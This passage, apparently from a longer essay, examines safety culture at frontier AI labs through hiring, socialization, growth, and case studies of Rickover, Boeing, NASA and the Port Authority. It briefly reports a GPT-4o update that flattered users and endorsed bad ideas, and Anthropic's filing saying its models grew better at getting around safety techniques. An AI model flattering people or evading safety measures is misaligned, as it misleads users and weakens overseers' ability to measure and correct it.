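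Anthropic accepts some preparation. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 the company was asking applicants to write 200 to 400 words on "Why Anthropic?" without help from AI. By July, Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) encouraged applicants to polish their own first drafts with its model Claude and to practise interview answers with it. Applicants still could not use AI in live interviews unless the company said otherwise.

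Coaching could make interviews much worse at selecting sincere candidates. Suppose that 30% of candidates would really put safety ahead of their shares, and that 80% of these people and 30% of the rest pass the interview. Of every 100 candidates, 24 sincere ones and 21 others pass, so just over half of those who pass are sincere, compared with 30% if candidates were picked at random. If coaching then raises the pass rate of the others to 60%, 42 of them pass, and only 36% of those who pass are sincere. That is only slightly better than picking at random, though the interview would still feel searching to everyone involved.

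Tests that require candidates to give something up are harder to game. Ivan Vendrov, who joined Anthropic after interviewing there in 2022, recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that the recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had done. A pledge of that size is better evidence of motive than a description of how one would feel if the shares collapsed. But the recruiter asked after Anthropic had decided it wanted him, and he says he was persuaded to join by a co-founder's remark that serious people in Washington trusted him. References are another check, because former colleagues have seen how a person behaved when it mattered. Anthropic reportedly asks referees how the candidate handled conflict and ethical friction at work.

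Interviewers can also deceive themselves. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), the sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired for elite American law firms, investment banks and consultancies, and observed recruitment inside one firm. More than half of the people she interviewed ranked cultural fit as the most important criterion at the interview stage. In practice they looked for candidates who shared their leisure interests, background and way of presenting themselves, and they often gave this more weight than how productive a candidate was likely to be. Most of them thought they were picking good colleagues.

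Having read the same essays as the interviewer could help a candidate at an AI lab the way sharing a sport does at a bank. Someone who has followed online debates about AI risk for years will discuss it fluently, and an interviewer who has followed them too may mistake that fluency for conviction. A process engineer who has spent twenty years preventing explosions might seem to have thought much less about the subject. Written criteria like those Daniela Amodei recommends are a sensible protection, but they are less effective when interviewers ask different questions.

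An employer could try to measure character more directly, with a personality test. In *A Meta-Analysis of Personality and Workplace Safety* (2015), Beus, Dhanani and McCord combined studies of how personality relates to unsafe behaviour at work, such as ignoring safety procedures. Agreeable and conscientious people behaved more safely, with correlations of roughly 0.25 for both traits. Extraverted and neurotic people behaved somewhat less safely, while openness to new experience made no difference. Sensation seeking, the thrill-seeking part of extraversion, predicted unsafe behaviour better than extraversion as a whole.

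A correlation of 0.25 is useful but modest. If an employer hired only from the more agreeable half of its applicants, about 58% of its recruits would come from the safer-behaving half, compared with 50% if it ignored personality. Beus and colleagues also compared personality with safety climate, and climate accounted for most of the explained variation in behaviour. So what people think their workplace values seems to matter more than their temperament.

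These findings may not transfer to a lab. Agreeable workers are probably safer in a factory because they follow the rules and look out for their coworkers. In a lab, safety may depend on a researcher telling a popular manager that the launch should wait, which an agreeable person may find especially hard. Kovařík lists hiring people who are shy to speak up as another way for a company to become reckless without any bad employees. A lab that looks for kind people with low egos should also check whether they can raise objections when doing so is uncomfortable.

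### Rickover's interviews

Admiral Hyman Rickover made the most famous attempt to keep a dangerous technology safe by interviewing the people who would run it. He led the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme from the late 1940s until 1982 and personally interviewed the officers who applied to join it, about 14,000 people by the usual count. Most accounts of the interviews come from the candidates, who may have embellished them over the years, but the accounts are broadly consistent.

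Applicants first faced technical questions from several of Rickover's engineers. Then they saw the admiral, often for only a few minutes. He sat some of them on a chair with shortened front legs, so they kept sliding forward, and sent others to wait in a closet when he disliked an answer. He had their academic records in front of him and asked why they had done badly in particular courses, and excuses made things worse.

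Jimmy Carter, the future president, described his own interview in *Why Not the Best?* (1975). For more than two hours, Rickover let him choose subjects he knew well and asked harder and harder questions until he ran out of answers. When Rickover then asked how he had done at the Naval Academy, Carter said proudly that he had come 59th in a class of 820. Rickover asked whether he had done his best. Carter began to say yes, remembered times when he hadn't, and admitted it. Rickover asked, "Why not?" and turned his chair around to end the interview, but Carter got the job.

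Rickover seems to have wanted people who would admit to a superior that they did not know something or had fallen short, even when it might count against them. That is a sensible requirement for someone who will report on the state of a reactor. Because he was not testing whether candidates held the right views on the dangers of nuclear power, his method largely avoids the problem in Kovařík's argument. It was also less open to coaching than a question about a hypothetical share price, since he could check much of what candidates told him against their records.

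The programme's safety record is excellent. The US Navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident, whereas several Soviet submarines had fatal ones. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* in 1963 and the *Scorpion* in 1968. A reactor accident does not seem to have caused either loss, although a reactor shutdown probably helped keep the *Thresher* from surfacing.

It is impossible to say how much of this the interviews achieved, because Rickover never admitted a random sample of the people he had turned down to compare with his officers. Those he accepted spent about a year in training, half of it at a working reactor, and faced repeated examinations throughout their careers. Rickover also controlled the design of the reactors, insisted on wide safety margins and held posts in both the Navy and the civilian atomic agency, which gave him unusual power to overrule people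 who were in a hurry. Any of these could have mattered more than the interviews. In 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, he told a congressional subcommittee that people always wanted to find one key to his programme and that there wasn't one, because each part depended on all the others.

The interviews may have worked partly by making an impression on the people who passed. An officer who had been through one knew that the head of the programme cared about details and would hold him personally responsible. A lab's chief executive could send a similar message, though it would take a lot of time. But the interviews depended on one man's judgment and temper, and they must have put off some officers who would have done well.

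Rickover's successors continued to interview officers, but this has not kept dishonesty out of the fleet. In 2007 a routine examination uncovered records that crew members of the submarine *Hampton* had falsified to hide that they had skipped required checks on the reactor's water. The Navy removed the submarine's captain after the discovery.

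## How newcomers learn the culture, and what fast growth does to it

Rickover followed his interviews with about a year of training. Nobody has reported a frontier lab training its recruits for that long. A new engineer at a lab may change a live product within days, and learns what the company values mostly by watching colleagues. The recruit notices whether people mention an awkward test result in meetings, who gets promoted, and what happens to somebody who delays a launch. A cautious person who sees a colleague lose standing over a delay may well become less cautious.

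### Ways of teaching a recruit

*Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (Van Maanen and Schein, 1977) sorts the methods organizations use to socialize newcomers into six pairs of opposites. QIC-WD's *Organizational Socialization*, a guide for child welfare agencies, plainly defines most of them.

- Collective or individual: recruits go through the same experience as a group, or each has a different one. In 2008 Facebook, now Meta, started a "Bootcamp" that put new engineers of every rank through about six weeks of shared induction.
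- Formal or informal: recruits train apart from experienced staff, or learn by trial and error among them. Bootcamp was a mixture, because its recruits also fixed faults in the real product.
- Sequential or random: recruits pass through distinct stages, or they don't. Rickover's officers went from a classroom to a working reactor and then to a ship.
- Fixed or variable: the process has a timetable, or takes as long as it takes. Anthropic runs a fellowship in safety research that lasts a set number of months, after which some fellows join the staff.
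- Serial or disjunctive: somebody who has done a similar job guides the recruit, or nobody does. The first people in a lab's newest team have no predecessor to copy.
- Investiture or divestiture: the organization affirms who the recruits already are, or tries to strip some of it away, as an army does with haircuts and uniforms. OpenAI and Anthropic do this very mildly when they give engineers the title "member of technical staff" whatever their seniority elsewhere.

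Researchers call the first option in each pair "institutionalized" and the second "individualized". Ashforth and Saks, in *Socialization tactics*, surveyed business school graduates four and ten months into new jobs. Graduates whose employers used institutionalized methods felt more committed to the organization, identified with it more and were less inclined to quit. They also made fewer attempts to change how their jobs were done. Graduates whose employers used individualized methods rated their own performance higher.

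These are self-reports, but they suggest that an organized induction, though probably the best way for a lab to pass on careful habits, may also produce staff who follow a procedure without asking whether it still makes sense. The nuclear experts who first defined safety culture wanted a questioning attitude as well as good procedures.

OpenAI seems to have leaned towards the individualized approach, at least for a time. Calvin French-Owen joined as an engineer in May 2024 and stayed about a year. He wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that when he arrived and asked for the next quarter's roadmap, he learned there wasn't one, and that people with a good idea generally started work on it. A recruit in that setting quickly learns to take initiative, but picks up caution only if the nearest colleagues happen to practise it.

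### What founders leave behind

Some of what recruits learn may date from the company's first months. Sociologists call this imprinting. The best evidence on it comes from a Stanford project that interviewed founders and chief executives of young Silicon Valley technology firms in the mid-1990s. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) used data on 100 firms to examine how founders' ideas about employment shaped later personnel practices. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) examined what happened to staff when those ideas changed.

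The researchers asked founders whether they had started with an organizational model in mind. They classified the answers by what would keep employees at the firm, how the firm would choose them and how it would control their work. There were 36 possible combinations, but about 70% of founders gave answers that matched or nearly matched one of just five.

| Model | Why people stay | Basis for hiring | Means of control | Share of founders |
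|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Colleagues and culture | 34% |
| Commitment | Emotional bond with the firm | Cultural fit | Colleagues and culture | 13% |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 11% |
| Autocracy | Pay | Skills for the task | The boss's direct oversight | 7% |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures | 6% |

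From the outside, Anthropic looks closest to the commitment model, since it interviews for values and appeals to a shared mission. OpenAI looks more like a mix of the engineering and star models.

Founders were recalling plans they had made years earlier, and might have adjusted their memories to fit how the firm turned out. If so, the current chief executive's model for the firm should have predicted its present organization better than the founder's recalled model did. But of the two, only the founder's model predicted how heavily the firm relied on managers and administrators.

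The analysis of turnover covers 93 firms in the early 1990s. In its simplest version, the square root of the percentage of staff who leave each year is 2.594 + 0.660*n*, where *n* is how many of the three answers had changed since the founding. Turnover is therefore 2.594², or about 7% a year, if nothing has changed, and (2.594 + 1.98)², or about 21%, if all three answers have. Baron and colleagues report an increase of only 3.92 percentage points because they square 1.98 alone, leaving out the starting level.

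Most of the people who left seem to have been long-serving employees. Firms that had changed their model had a larger share of employees with under six months' service and a smaller share with over five years, even after the researchers allowed for recent turnover. Replacing the chief executive made little difference to turnover unless the model changed too. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) extended the work to firms' survival and value in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, and again found that changing the model was more destabilizing than replacing the founder with an outsider as chief executive.

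Abandoning the commitment or star model appeared to be the most disruptive change, and moving to bureaucracy also tended to drive people out. But Baron and colleagues could not date the changes, so in some firms high turnover may have prompted the new model. Some of the comparisons also rest on a handful of firms.

Safety in a large organization needs formal procedures, such as required tests and written sign-offs, but a lab that introduces them to become safer may drive out the early employees who were careful without being told. Starting with procedures seems to avoid this problem. Firms that began as bureaucracies and stayed that way did not lose significantly more people than other stable firms. A founder of one such firm made an employee handbook her first task as chief executive, when the company was still tiny.

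The interviews are also relevant to labs that sell shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026. In one interview, a chief executive said everyone had worked hard for six years to go public, and worried about what would motivate them once they could sell their stock. The company was considering a revenue target as its next goal. A lab with a mission should find it easier to choose a better goal, if its staff still believe in the mission by then.

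### How quickly the first staff become a minority

Growth can change who passes on the culture even if the founders' model stays the same. Suppose a lab of 1,000 people doubles to 2,000 in one year and to 4,000 in the next, while 15% of the remaining original staff leave each year. After two years about 720 of them are left, or 18% of the total, and after a third year at the same rates they make up less than 8%.

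Persuading people to stay would help less than slowing growth. If none of the original staff left, they would make up only 25% of the lab after two doublings. If the lab instead grew by 20% a year and kept losing 15% of the original staff each year, they would make up 50% after two years.

Fast growth also leaves fewer experienced people to teach each recruit. If a lab of 1,000 loses 15% of its staff in a year and only replaces them, it has 850 experienced people for 150 recruits, or nearly six per recruit. If it doubles to 2,000 instead, it has the same 850 people for 1,150 recruits, and many of those recruits will learn the job from somebody who arrived a few months before them.

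But a culture can outlast the people who started it. Suppose everyone in the original lab of 1,000 shares a careful way of working, and 70% of recruits adopt it. If newer staff also leave at 15% a year, about 75% of the staff will share it after two doublings, although fewer than one in five were there at the start. If only 30% of recruits adopt it, about 43% of the staff will share it. So choosing and teaching recruits well matters more than keeping veterans, though the lab needs veterans to do the teaching.

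The real labs have grown at least as fast as the imaginary one. Pasricha reports in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that OpenAI went from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 later that year. French-Owen wrote that the company had a little over 1,000 employees when he joined and more than 3,000 a year later, when he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues.

The OpenAI employee leogao likewise said that the company had roughly doubled every year. In leogao's view, a culture inevitably splinters at that pace, as recruits from Google or Amazon find others from the same company, carry on as before and form "little googletowns and amazontowns". So many engineers arrived from Meta that OpenAI reminded French-Owen of Meta's early years. These are two people's impressions, but they suggest that newcomers bring habits with them, which the arithmetic leaves out. A group from a company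 where a bad release causes only a day of complaints may keep treating releases as low-risk.

Recent growth has also brought in people for quite different work. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes how OpenAI recruited senior people from large technology companies, several of them to help it sell to businesses. OpenAI also planned to more than triple its Dublin staff to 350, so at least two-thirds of the staff there would be new (*OpenAI to expand Dublin workforce threefold as European operations grow*, The News International, 2026).

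Anthropic has grown even faster. It had 85 employees at the start of 2023, by Pasricha's account, and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its registration filing (cited in EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026). Its headcount therefore doubled about every seven and a half months. If all 85 had stayed, they would now be 1.6% of the staff. A lack of money is unlikely to slow hiring soon, since the company's revenue per employee is only slightly below Nvidia's (Fried, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, 2026).

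Anthropic's leaders evidently see the danger, and the culture interview is one defence against it. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he spends a third or perhaps 40% of his time on keeping the company's culture good, and that he speaks to the whole staff every two weeks. The company had about 2,500 people then and 5,300 by September, so more than half of the September staff had joined since February. If he works 60 hours a week for 48 weeks a year, 40% of his time comes to about 13 minutes a year for each of the 5,300. He can reach them all only by talking to everyone at once, and he cannot learn from these talks whether a team's manager contradicts him afterwards.

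### Boeing after the merger

Boeing is probably the best-known example of a company whose safety declined after it came to see itself differently. In August 1997 it bought a rival, McDonnell Douglas, whose chief executive, Harry Stonecipher, became president of the merged company. People joked that McDonnell Douglas had bought Boeing with Boeing's money. Before the merger, Boeing was known for being run by engineers and spending heavily on new airliners. McDonnell Douglas earned most of its money from military aircraft, watched costs closely and had a failing airliner business.

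Boeing's engineers and technicians went on strike for 40 days in 2000, partly because they felt that managers no longer respected them. The next year the company moved its headquarters from Seattle, near its main airliner factories, to Chicago. Stonecipher, by then chief executive, told the *Chicago Tribune* in 2004 that he had changed the culture so that Boeing would be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". He added that Boeing was still a great engineering firm, but that people invest in a company to make money.

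In 2011 Boeing decided to fit its 737 airliner with larger, more efficient engines, and called the result the 737 MAX. The engines sat further forward and higher, which affected how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

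In its September 2020 findings, the US House transportation committee blamed cost and schedule pressure, mistaken technical assumptions, a "culture of concealment" at Boeing and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated unexpectedly, while Boeing's safety analysis assumed four. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The committee also obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

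So some of Boeing's engineers were still asking the right questions nearly twenty years after the merger. McDonnell Douglas's workforce was less than half the size of Boeing's and did not overwhelm its engineers. But the merger changed who ran the company and what they rewarded, and those leaders had much more influence than the engineers over what happened to the questions.

Some other explanations for the crashes do not require a change of culture. Airbus had begun selling a more efficient version of its competing airliner, and in 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was about to order it. A company run by engineers would have felt that pressure too. Airlines also wanted pilots to be able to switch to Boeing's new aircraft without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required the training. This gave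 Boeing a strong reason to play down MCAS.

Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including a sensor that a Florida repair shop had miscalibrated, poor maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency. When the US Justice Department settled a fraud charge with Boeing in 2021, it blamed two technical pilots for deceiving the FAA and said the misconduct was not pervasive. Its conclusion is hard to reconcile with the House committee's account, though prosecutors were considering a narrower question.

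The old Boeing was also less safe than the story implies. Two 737 crashes, in 1991 and 1994, killed 157 people, and American investigators traced both to a flaw in rudder controls that Boeing had designed in the 1960s. Boeing disputed that explanation for years. We cannot tell how much the new identity contributed to the later failures, because there is no unmerged Boeing to compare. The case that it contributed something is fairly strong, because Stonecipher said what he was trying to do and the failures were the kind his critics had feared.

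A company can also say the right things about safety again without convincing its staff. After the crashes, Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture, and the expert panel reported in February 2024. After interviewing more than 250 people and reading over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, the panel found a "disconnect" on safety culture between senior managers and the rest of the organization. Some employees did not know how to use the systems for reporting safety concerns, and some doubted that the company would protect them if they did. To make retaliation harder, Boeing had reorganized the unit that does certification work for the FAA, but the panel concluded that managers could still retaliate, for instance through pay decisions.

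Dilution contributed more clearly to a later accident. Boeing's workforce fell from about 161,000 to 141,000 in 2020, during the pandemic, and had grown to 171,000 by the end of 2023. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, because factory workers had removed it and put it back without its four bolts. The only member of the factory's door team who had opened such a panel before was on holiday when the panel was removed. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers.

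## How a lab's picture of itself affects its response to warnings

Managers may ignore a question like the Boeing engineer's about the single sensor because the answer would be expensive, or because the question conflicts with what they believe about their organization, such as that it builds safe aircraft. The evidence that self-image has this effect comes from case studies, employee surveys and experiments with online workers. Nobody has published such a study of a frontier lab, so outsiders have to judge the labs by what they say and do in public.

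### The Port Authority and the homeless

The best-known study of the subject is *Keeping an Eye on the Mirror* (1991), in which Jane Dutton and Janet Dukerich examined how the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey dealt with homeless people on its property. The Port Authority runs airports, bridges, tunnels and a large bus terminal in Manhattan. Its staff most often described it as a professional organization with technical expertise, and not a social services agency, according to Oklahoma State University's *Real World Case Study*. They also saw it as ethical, committed to the region and good at fixing things.

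In 1982 the number of homeless people in the bus terminal rose because many cheap hotels in Manhattan had closed. The Port Authority, which had just enlarged and renovated the building, treated this as a police matter and used a law against loitering to remove people. By 1985 there were homeless people in its airports and at the World Trade Center too. Managers now had to budget for the problem. Those at the bus terminal looked for social services agencies that would take people in, but their aim was still to get the homeless out.

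In 1987 New York City repealed its loitering law, and crack cocaine was making more people homeless. The Port Authority's police union, which was in a contract dispute, spread damaging stories about the agency in the press, and the public began to worry that it was evicting homeless people inhumanely. Managers set up a central team and paid for research, and by 1988 the Port Authority was funding two drop-in centres. When city officials were unwilling to run them, Port Authority staff became resigned to helping the homeless themselves and began to feel heroic about it. By 1989 they saw the Port Authority as a "quiet advocate" for the homeless.

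The Port Authority staff's picture of their organization first delayed action and then encouraged it. While they thought of themselves as transport experts, they could regard homelessness as somebody else's job. When the press made the Port Authority look cruel, they had to act to keep believing that it was ethical and could fix things. It's hard to say how much of the change was due to identity, because the repeal of the loitering law also took away the Port Authority's main tool. But the repeal alone doesn't explain why the Port Authority, which ran bridges and airports, paid for drop-in centres.

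Staff who see their lab as a research organization might similarly think they are not responsible for what customers do with its models. If the Port Authority's experience is any guide, bad publicity would change their minds faster than an internal report, but with a catastrophic risk, the publicity might come too late to prevent the harm.

### How organizations protect their self-esteem

Andrew Brown and Ken Starkey offer a general theory of this resistance in *Organizational Identity and Learning* (2000). They take from psychoanalysis the idea that people protect their self-esteem by keeping out information that threatens it, and argue that members of an organization do this collectively. Members may deny a problem, or rationalize by finding a respectable reason for what they wanted to do anyway. They may also idealize the organization, escape into fantasies about it, or cling to its symbols.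 At a lab, "our safety team would have caught that" could be idealization, though it could also be true.

Brown and Starkey don't think these defences are always harmful, since people who took every criticism to heart would get little done. They recommend that members regularly question how they see their organization and discuss what it might become. The theory is hard to test, because a critic can describe any rejection of criticism as a defence, even when the criticism was wrong. It is easier to apply when we know what the critics predicted and what happened next, as we do for NASA.

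### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, and some wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but managers turned them down. On 1 February, the damaged wing failed as *Columbia* re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died.

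NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003). The board traced part of that culture to the moon landing of 1969, which left the staff with an image of NASA as a "perfect place". NASA's main task then changed to flying a reusable vehicle repeatedly on a tight budget, but the image survived. In trying to preserve it, human space flight managers "lost their ability to accept criticism" and rejected the recommendations of many outside panels.

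The outsiders' warnings turned out to be about right. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, put the shuttle's reliability at between 97% and 99%. It calculated that at 98%, there was an even chance of losing a shuttle within 34 flights. The next year a committee led by the aerospace executive Norman Augustine wrote that NASA was likely to lose another shuttle "in the next several years". In September 2001 a senior NASA official testified that the agency had cut the risk more than fivefold. *Columbia* broke up less than a year and a half later, on the programme's 113th flight. With the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, that made two failures, a reliability of 98.2%. Two failures are too few to measure reliability precisely, but they fit the 1989 estimate well.

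Self-image can also influence whether people must prove that something is dangerous or that it is safe. Before the *Challenger* launch, NASA required a contractor to prove that it was unsafe to fly, when it should have demanded proof that it was safe. Engineers studying the foam strike on *Columbia* faced much the same demand. They needed pictures to find out whether the damage was serious, but managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would request any. Under such a rule, uncertainty counts in favour of carrying on, whereas a requirement to prove that the wing was sound would have given managers a reason to get the pictures.

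Foam had come off on most shuttle flights before Columbia's last one, and every shuttle it hit had returned. People who already believed that NASA knew how to fly safely must have seen this as confirmation. In its first briefings to the investigators, NASA said that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that this account "did not reflect reality". The people who gave the briefings may well have believed the account, which would have made it harder for anyone inside NASA to correct.

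NASA was also short of money. The shuttle budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and the programme's workforce fell from about 30,000 in 1993 to 17,500 in 2002. In 1994 NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, said of warnings that budget cuts would affect the shuttle's safety, "I think that's a bunch of crap." Managers were also under intense pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station by a fixed date.

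A humbler agency would have faced the same budget cuts and much the same schedule. But photographing the wing would have cost little compared with losing a shuttle, so money alone is a poor explanation for the refusal to do so. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, because the board found that in most cases the human space flight programme was extremely aggressive in reducing threats to safety.

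### Doing wrong for a good employer

Belief in an employer can also affect what ordinary staff are willing to do. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, studied misconduct meant to help the organization, such as hiding a product's faults from customers. They expected employees who identified strongly with their employer to be more prone to it.

*Why Employees Do Bad Things for Companies They Love*, from the BYU Marriott School of Management, describes two studies in which researchers surveyed hundreds of workers. The researchers were surprised to find that identifying with a company was not enough by itself to make employees willing to do wrong for it. Strongly identified employees were more willing if they also believed strongly in returning favours, and so felt indebted to an employer that treated them well. A generous lab with a devoted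 staff could easily have many such people.

Later research suggests that identification has a small effect. *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi, 2023) combined 31 samples totaling 8,861 participants and found a correlation of 0.188 between identification and this kind of misconduct. At that correlation, about 56% of employees who identify more strongly than average would also be more prone to misconduct than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

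Self-interest may matter more than generosity when people break rules to help their employer. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024) found that such misconduct had an average correlation of 0.33 with self-interested traits and motives and 0.09 with more generous ones. Many people who break rules for their employer presumably expect to gain from it themselves. At a lab whose staff own valuable shares, an employee who leaves an awkward test result out of a launch report might be acting from loyalty, greed or both, and might not know which.

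Moral licensing, or behaving worse after a good deed, is a different danger. List and Momeni tested for it in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* by hiring people online to transcribe images. They paid part of the wage in advance. Workers could cheat by keeping this money without finishing the job or by reporting readable images as unreadable. Some workers read that the firm would donate to UNICEF's education programmes.

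In the 2017 version of the study, with more than 3,000 workers, the message increased the number who cheated by 20%. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, the version published in 2021, reports a 24% increase among more than 1,500 workers. These are relative increases, so if 10 workers in 100 would cheat without the message, about 12 would cheat with it.

The wording made a difference. Cheating rose by 30% when the firm said it was donating "on behalf of" the workers, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*. In a second experiment, List and Momeni moved part of the wage to charity, and cheating rose by 25% when they moved 5% of it and by 53% when they moved 29%. But those workers were also earning less, so some may have cheated out of resentment.

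*Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018) found the opposite effect. The researchers hired online workers to make market research calls and leave five voicemails, and secretly owned the phone numbers, so they knew which calls the workers had really made. Workers who had learned of the employer's good works misreported 0.65 fewer of the five calls on average. Signing an honour code reduced the number by 0.54. Neither measure stopped workers from claiming bonuses they had not earned.

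Burbano and Chiles point out that List and Momeni's main results were statistically significant only when the message credited the workers with the donation. In their own survey of about 200 full-time employees, people said they would feel worse about lying to an employer that did good. But in the phone-call experiment, workers who said they volunteered for charities were more likely to misbehave. So perhaps a good cause makes people more honest when they credit their employer for it and less honest when they credit themselves.

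Many people at the labs probably give themselves moral credit for working there, especially if they took the job to make AI safer. A researcher who regards joining the careful lab as a good deed might be a little less strict about the next test result. This is a guess, because the experiments involved short online jobs in which the misconduct harmed the employer, whereas skipping a safety test would save the lab time, at least at first.

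### "If we don't build it, someone less careful will"

The most common defence of building dangerous AI is that somebody else would build it anyway, and less carefully. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if humanity was going to develop AI regardless, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that year. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, partly over how to develop AI safely, and Musk set up xAI as an alternative to OpenAI and Google. The same argument has helped create several competitors in a race that each considers dangerous.

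In the discussion under *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, leogao wrote that people at OpenAI justify their work by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't, and that another company would carry on if OpenAI stopped. Another commenter wrote that a responsible company could use its power to argue for good policies, take cheap precautions that a rival would not bother with, and show others that those precautions work.

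The argument may be right, but it depends on how much competition adds to each lab's risk, as well as on which lab is most careful. For example, a careless lab working alone might have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful lab a 6% chance. If the careful lab joins the race and each is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk falls to 8%. But competition may lead both labs to cut their testing. If this adds 3 percentage points to each lab's risk, the overall risk rises to 11%, so the careful lab has made the world more dangerous by joining, even though it is safer than its rival. In this example, joining does harm if competition adds more than 2 points to each lab's risk.

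Staff at the careful lab can easily see that they are more careful than their rival, and this is pleasant to think about. They are less likely to notice how much their own releases have pushed the rival to hurry.

Evidence that a lab's own model is dangerous would normally be a reason to slow down. But staff who believe their lab is the careful one may conclude that staying ahead is now even more important, because if they find the problem hard, their rivals must be in worse trouble. If they respond to every warning this way, no result can count against continuing. A lab could avoid this by writing down in advance what evidence would convince it that its participation was making things worse, such as rivals releasing models sooner in response to its own releases.

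OpenAI also sees itself as a company that practises "iterative deployment", and this affects how it handles warnings. Iterative deployment means releasing a series of gradually more capable systems so that society can adapt and the company can learn from how people use them. Altman argued for it in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). The argument is reasonable, because millions of users will find problems that laboratory tests miss. But the approach also makes it easier to release a model despite doubts, since the release is itself a kind of test.

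In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought an update to its GPT-4o model made the model's behaviour feel slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because other tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The updated model turned out to flatter people excessively and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, published an account of its mistake and promised to give more weight to testers' impressions. That is how learning from deployment should work, but it relied on OpenAI being able to see the fault and undo it, and it might not be able to do either in a catastrophic failure.

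### Anthropic's choices in February 2026

Anthropic has staked more on its reputation for caution than any other lab has. It told investors in October 2026 that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

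Readers of Anthropic's S-1 share filing disagreed about how frank it was. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest from any company preparing to go public. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline".

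Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound as normal as possible. Both readings are fair. The warnings are unusual, but companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so including them takes little sacrifice. What Anthropic has been willing to give up is more informative, and two decisions in one week of February 2026 provide a comparison.

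The first decision weakened a promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2023 policy set out the protections Anthropic would need before building more capable models, and committed it to pausing if they were not ready. On 24 February, Anthropic replaced it with a version that dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if rivals were racing ahead. The new version added regular public risk reports and some outside review. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic takes a similar position in the October filing and is unwilling to slow frontier development on its own.

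There is a decent case for the change. A lab that no longer intends to keep a promise should say so, and a pause by one company might achieve little. But the old promise mattered most in this situation, when keeping it would mean falling behind. Anthropic abandoned it on the grounds that somebody less careful would carry on, an argument that was already familiar when it made the promise.

Two days later Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, objecting to mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a risk to national security. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company in violation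 of its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic's refusal to give in to the Pentagon is good evidence that a public identity can constrain a company. Anthropic had described itself for years as the responsible lab, and giving in would have embarrassed it in front of its staff, customers and potential hires. It could have justified giving in by reasoning that a less careful lab would supply the Pentagon instead. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, though it said the agreement kept similar limits.

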